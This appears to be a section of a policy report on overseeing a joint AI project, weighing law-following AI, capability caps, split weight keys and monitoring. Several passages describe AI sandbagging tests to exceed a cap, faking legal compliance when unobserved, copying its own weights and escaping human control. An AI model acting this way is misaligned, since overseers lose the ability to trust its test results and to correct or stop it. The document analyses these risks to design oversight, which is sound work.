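*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes other objections raised at a meeting of more than forty scholars. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. Developers would have to choose whether an agent reads a law by its wording or its purpose, and the agent would apply that choice on a huge scale. Some participants feared that treating AI agents as separate legal actors would draw attention away from the companies that make them. But few disputed that the threat of lawsuits would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters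 human officials.

More capable AI could also do harm without breaking any law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful when an AI takes them with superhuman intellect, speed or scale. For example, a lobbyist does nothing wrong by talking to a few voters about an upcoming decision, and an AI that held private conversations with a million voters the week before an assembly vote might not be breaking the law either.

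#### Can anyone tell whether an AI follows the law?

Hernandez Delgado's main objection is that developers have no robust technical way to guarantee that an advanced AI will follow any rule, legal or ethical. An agent might learn "performative compliance", behaving lawfully when tested and differently when oversight weakens. An agent trained on the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one trained on its spirit has to judge the law's purpose, which brings back the arguments over values that the proposal tries to avoid. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves don't expect AI agents to follow the law by default.

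Testing even an honest agent would take a lot of work. To be 95 percent confident that an agent breaks the law no more than once in a million decisions, a tester needs about 3 million test decisions without a violation. At one violation per million decisions, the invented project's agents could still break the law 3,000 times between sittings of the assembly.

The director could also retrain a copy of the AI to obey her. Law-following AI would therefore be a much better safeguard if no one person could access the weights alone.

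### Capping capability, or not building the system

The simplest way to keep an organization from using superhuman AI against its overseers is to prevent it from having that AI. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a US government project keep the option of abandoning rapid AGI development and decide in advance what level of risk would force it to stop. The technical staff and the leadership could each call an emergency pause.

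Her plan would require staff to report on a regular schedule, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. In 2025, the factor that triggered testing was 2 at OpenAI, 4 at Anthropic and 6 at Google DeepMind. A hundredfold increase in effective compute would therefore trigger six checks at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Because capabilities can appear suddenly, she wants staff to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would force a pause.

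Forethought has also outlined a temporary cap. When AI crossed certain capability thresholds, the US would stop frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties for what came next. Forethought is unsure whether the enforcement and technical details would work. A month also looks optimistic, since Intelsat's members took nine years to replace their interim agreement on satellites, a simpler subject than AI.

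A cap's one large advantage over the other limits is that the project would have to defeat it with AI from below the cap. That AI could still be very persuasive, but it wouldn't be superhuman at everything.

The greatest pressure on a cap would probably come from outside the project. A cap means giving up or delaying the benefits of better AI, and members might abandon it if they thought a rival country was about to overtake them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect similar pressure to push governments into using AI agents. Someone could also build a forbidden system in secret, which would become easier as better algorithms reduced the computing power required. A model could also exceed the cap undetected by deliberately doing badly on tests.

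### Four questions for each limit

The table compares the six limits by what outsiders need to see and what could go wrong. "The gap" is the point when the project's AI clearly outmatches its overseers and their tools.

| Limit | What must an outsider be able to observe? | Who could defeat it? | Does superhuman AI make that easier? | Must it be in place before the gap opens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
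| Split control of weights and computing | That nobody has a complete copy or a secret data center | Enough keyholders, or anyone who can copy the weights | Yes, through persuasion and hacking | Yes, because nobody can recall a copy |
| Several suppliers and shared capabilities | How far outsiders' AI lags behind the project's | A developer that pulls ahead, or a government that controls the suppliers | Yes, if it speeds up AI research | Yes, because rivals may never catch up |
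| Narrow mandate | What large training runs are for and how the project uses the results | The project, or anyone who retrains a permitted model | Yes, by disguising what a model can do | Yes, because the project could refuse a narrower one later |
| Sunset clause or lapsing budget | Whether the project stops when its authority or money runs out | Members who renew it automatically, or a project with its own income | Yes, through persuasion and by making members dependent | Yes, and the first expiry date should come before the gap too |
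| Law-following AI | How the AI behaves when it doesn't expect a test | Whoever controls its training, or the AI itself | Yes, because it could better fake compliance | Yes, before AI replaces the staff who might refuse |
| Capability cap | The size of training runs and what the models can really do | A secret developer, or governments that lift the cap | Only if someone has already broken the cap | Yes, by definition |

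Timing is the most consistent problem. An organization with a decisive advantage would have no need to accept a new limit, so members would have to agree on all six limits while the danger still looked hypothetical. They would have the most bargaining power then, but the least evidence to persuade each other.

Overseers' ignorance weakens some limits more than others. Split keys and sunset clauses can stop the project even if nobody has noticed a violation, as long as keyholders and members refuse when in doubt. If they usually approve unless given a reason not to, as Congress did with Section 215, the project can continue by keeping its secrets.

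Members would also have to protect the limits from amendment. Under Forethought's draft treaty, two thirds of the votes can amend the treaty. If company purchases of non-voting shares pushed the US past that threshold, it could repeal every limit alone, legally and in public. Members could prevent this by requiring approval from six of the nine founders for any change to the limits, but the limits would then depend on how easily six governments can be won over.

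## Must structural limits replace monitoring?

Members who had agreed on such limits might ask why they still needed a panel of inspectors. If the project's AI were far ahead of the inspectors, their reports might be worth little and could give members false confidence. The argument for relying on limits alone has three premises:

1. Monitoring works only if overseers can evaluate what they see.
2. A large enough gap in capability removes that ability.
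3. Without it, overseers can control the organization only by restricting what it is able to do.

If all three are true, structural limits have to replace monitoring once the gap is large enough. Much of the support for the first two comes from Rost, who argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that delegation depends on this. But he is writing about an AI that governs, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should give up monitoring.

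### Do overseers have to evaluate what they see?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the authority to intervene, the willingness to do so and a correct picture of the situation among the things overseers need. There also has to be an intervention that would work. Nobody disciplined the CIA staff who searched the Senate committee's drive, although the facts were easy to understand. Structural limits don't fix that unwillingness to act, since an assembly that won't punish the project might also be unwilling to refuse its requests.

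*The Two Boundaries* (2026) gives a different reason for preferring limits. A monitor can detect a violation only after it happens. To prevent one, it would need the power to block the system, which would make it more than a monitor. This problem remains even if overseers recognize every violation, so for irreversible harm it is a better argument for limits than the one about capability.

### Does a gap in capability remove that ability?

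A capability gap between inspectors and the organization's AI removes some of the inspectors' ability to monitor. Inspectors who couldn't find a secret loyalty in a model could still count chips and read electricity meters, and AI might help them with some of the harder work. So they would be unable to detect some violations when the gap is small and more as it grows, but perhaps never all of them.

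Nobody has measured how suddenly this would happen. *Too Big to Monitor?* (2025) found a rough threshold in inspections of American nursing homes. Counties with more than about 7 homes, and chains with more than about 34, accounted for a disproportionate share of severe federal interventions. The parallel is loose because the inspectors had too many homes to watch, which is a different problem from overseeing something smarter than they are. Still, monitoring got worse past a certain size, and the study recommended more federal oversight of the largest networks.

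### Are limits the only alternative?

Most limits stop the project from acting without somebody's consent. A keyholder asked to unlock a new model has to judge whether it is safe, much as an inspector would. If she can't tell, she can refuse every request and lose the benefits, or approve every request and protect nobody. Rost similarly argues that a formal power to override an AI is worth little if people lack the practical capacity to use it.

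Limits can also help overseers check project work that would otherwise be beyond them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends restricting what AI can do without further authorization, so that reviewers can concentrate on the decisions that matter most. Rost suggests confining a governing AI to areas where people can judge it by its results.

Suppose the invented project had to ask permission for 20 major steps each quarter, such as training or deploying a model. The panel's 30 inspectors have about 1,800 working days in total per quarter, so they could give each request 90 days. Without the limit, they would have to divide that time among three billion decisions. The third premise, that limits are a substitute for evaluation, is therefore wrong, because a good limit can make evaluation possible again.

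### An argument from principle

The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to want limits even if monitoring works perfectly. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere with her choices at will, even if that power is never used. In an interview with Persuasion, he describes a Roman image of a slave whose master is kind and easily fooled. The slave does more or less as he likes, but he is still unfree because he has a master.

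Suppose the panel correctly reports every quarter that the project hasn't spied on its members. If the project could start spying whenever it liked, the members would still depend on its goodwill, no matter how many clean reports the panel issued.

But Pettit doesn't demand that powerful bodies lose their power. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) explains that interference doesn't dominate someone who controls it. If a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and asks her to return it only on 24 hours' notice, she restricts his choices, but on his terms. Members could likewise accept a powerful project if they set its terms and could enforce them. They would need to know whether the project was keeping to those terms, so inspections would be part of their control.

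Rost doubts that Pettit's idea of control carries over to an AI far more capable than the people trying to contest its decisions. He suggests that domination might instead be avoided through constraints strong enough to hold no matter how capable the AI is, but he leaves open whether anyone can build a theory on that basis.

Simpson objects that nobody can meet Pettit's standard. He imagines a slave with three masters, at least two of whom must act together to interfere with him. All three are benevolent, so they leave the slave alone, but only because they choose not to combine. Other people could protect him, but they could combine against him too.

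The same is true of split keys. If six of nine governments can unlock the project's AI, six of them could agree to use it against the other three. The Netherlands could block this only if three other governments also refused.

A defender of Pettit could answer that domination requires a single agent who can act at will. No government could use the AI alone, so none would dominate the Netherlands, and splitting the keys would have ended domination, which clean inspection reports couldn't do. Simpson rejects this and concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue. If he is right, members with a split key must trust several governments instead of one director. The split is still worth having, because corrupting six governments is usually harder than corrupting one person. But it only makes abuse less likely, and Pettit holds that a low probability of interference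 isn't enough for freedom. His principle therefore gives members a reason to want power over the project but no reason to dismiss the inspectors.

### Aguirre's "Control Inversion"

Some people think that limits would fail too. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, argues that people couldn't control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Control, for him, means that people can understand the AI, change its goals, set boundaries on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why they would lose it:

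- Control pits people against a faster and more strategic opponent, which would win whatever constraints they started with.
- Even a perfectly well-meaning AI would think too fast and too deeply for human control to mean much.
- Competition pushes companies and governments to hand over authority and neglect safeguards.

He illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive who experiences time 50 times more slowly than her company. If she sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in *Import AI 435* (2025) how the company then develops well-meaning ways to work around her because it can't keep waiting for her decisions. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive". At the same ratio, an assembly that met every three months would leave the project alone for the equivalent of twelve and a half years between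 meetings.

The analogy works best against oversight that depends on people approving things. A structural limit, such as a lock, doesn't have to keep up with the company, because it stays in place while the chief executive is asleep. Aguirre has to rely on his claim that a more capable opponent would defeat any constraint to argue against such limits. That may be true, but nobody can test it on a system that doesn't exist. He allows that formally verified systems, whose designers prove mathematically that they behave as specified, might offer a path if developers expanded the systems' abilities slowly and with extreme care, but he thinks this would take a near-complete reversal of current practice.

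Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) similarly concludes that less intelligent agents can't "permanently" control more intelligent ones. Members of a joint project might settle for less than permanent control. A limit that held for five years could give them time to decide whether to build anything more powerful.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a struggle. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, other governments could end up in the same position. Elections and oversight boards might survive, but they would struggle to control the AI systems that carried out policy.

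Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, though possibly important ones, rather than to solve this problem. Limits reduce the value that AI could provide, and the greater the loss, the stronger the incentive to get around them. They also work badly if only some countries adopt them.

### What this means for an organization run by people

Aguirre writes about AI that nobody controls, and Kulveit and colleagues write about society as a whole. A joint project with a human director differs from both.

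Aguirre argues that whoever first builds superintelligence won't control it for long, if at all. If he is right, the director has her own reasons to want a working kill switch, so her interests partly match the panel's. If he is wrong and the AI obeys her, the danger is that she will misuse it. The two cases call for different limits. Split keys, for example, might stop a director from misusing a model, but they wouldn't stop a model that could copy its own weights.

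The argument about human participation applies more directly. At first the project would depend on its members for staff, money, land, electricity and legal permission, and each of these would give it a reason to cooperate with inspectors. As AI replaced the staff and sales covered the costs, those reasons would disappear one by one, without anyone breaking a rule or planning a takeover. Members could preserve some of them, for example by leasing chips to the project for only a year at a time.

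### The case against replacement

Structural limits still need monitoring, because somebody has to check that they stay in place. A split key is useless if the director has a secret copy of the weights, and a cap on training is useless if nobody looks for undeclared data centers. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026), a design for organizations staffed by AI agents, would route every important tool and password through one system that denies anything not expressly permitted. Only monitoring would reveal a shared password, an administrator's mistake or an unobserved channel, any of which would void the guarantee, as the paper acknowledges.

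*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency controls such as kill switches and rollbacks might also fail with agents that take irreversible actions.

Limits also can't cover every abuse in advance. A rule against reading member governments' email wouldn't stop the project from working out their plans from public purchases and officials' travel. An inspector or a worried employee could notice this and report it even though no rule forbade it.

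Deciding what a limit covers is difficult. Rost argues that an independent body should settle disputes about this, and he uses the European Union to show why its decisions have to be binding. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law goes beyond what the EU should decide. If enough do, the European Commission has to review the proposal, but it can still go ahead with it. In 2012 twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments, not because the parliaments were right.

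Finally, limits block useful work. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* calls the setting of permissions a "calibration problem", because a rule can deny legitimate work as well as allow too much. If a permission system wrongly blocked one in 10,000 of the three billion decisions the invented project makes in a quarter, it would block 300,000. Each of the panel's 30 inspectors would have to review one about every three minutes. They would soon be under pressure to grant blanket exemptions, which a project that was hiding something could also request.

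### How the answer depends on the gap

If the overseers' AI is as good as the project's, the argument for replacing monitoring with structural limits fails, because overseers can evaluate most of what they see. They would still want limits on anything irreversible, but they could set only a few and rely on inspection for the rest.

The argument for replacing monitoring is most persuasive when the overseers' AI lags behind the project's. Even then, overseers would do better with both limits and monitoring. Suppose a limit fails to stop 20 percent of attempted abuses, and inspectors who read the project's work recognize 20 percent of those that get through. If the failures are independent, 16 percent of attempts succeed unnoticed, hardly better than with the limit alone. If the inspectors instead monitor the limit itself, by checking seals, key logs and electricity use, and catch 70 percent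 of breaches, only 6 percent of attempts succeed unnoticed. These figures are invented, and an AI that could defeat the limit might also be good at hiding the breach. Still, as the gap between the two AIs grows, inspectors should probably spend less time on the AI's reasoning and more on checking that the limits are intact.

A legal limit may be no better than inspections at restraining an organization with a decisive advantage. Rost describes how the Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus won his war in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes such successes to the dictator's limited advantage in power and to a community that expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. Julius Caesar, who had loyal armies and no rival left to fear, became dictator for life in 44 BC despite the legal limit.

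Physical limits might last longer than legal ones, because a project with no chips of its own would need time to obtain them even if its lawyers found a way around the legal limits. Aguirre would expect a superintelligence to get around physical limits too. If he is right, members can protect themselves only by keeping the project from getting far enough ahead to do so.

### Agreeing while overseers can still refuse

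Members can demand limits only while the project needs something from them. Suppose the project is worth 100 to its leaders if members cooperate, and strict limits would reduce that to 70. The leaders would accept the limits as long as going ahead without the members was worth less than 70. At the start, without the members' money, chips and legal permission, going ahead alone might be worth only 10. Once the project had its own income and AI had replaced its staff, going ahead alone might be worth 90, and the leaders would refuse.

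They would also be tempted to break earlier limits, since they would get 90 by breaking them and only 70 by complying. An early agreement therefore lasts only if it keeps the members' cooperation valuable or sets a large enough penalty for breaking it. In this example, a penalty of more than 20 would be enough, provided members could still impose it. Placing data centers in several countries that can each cut off the power would protect the agreement better than a signed promise.

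Waiting for a disaster to create the political will for reform is risky even without AI. Rost cites research that found much more continuity than change in the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. The new Financial Stability Board, for instance, had no power to enforce its decisions. The same distribution of power that had made the financial system fragile also constrained its reform. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) takes the argument for acting early furthest and calls for closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence before anyone builds them.

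Members who acted early would be writing rules for AI they hadn't seen, so they could easily forbid something harmless and miss something dangerous. This is less of a problem for rights of access. Nobody needs to predict what a model will be able to do to establish a right to use the project's best model from the day the project does, or to read its logs without asking. The panel would also learn about each model as it appeared, instead of catching up after a crisis.

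Limits set early can also weaken over time. Rost expects legislatures that see an AI perform well to give it more and more authority, with a proper vote each time. In an emergency, the AI might exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards because the intervention worked. He recommends constitutional rules that are hard to change and emergency procedures agreed in advance. Members of a joint project could also make every emergency exemption expire within days unless the assembly meets and renews it.
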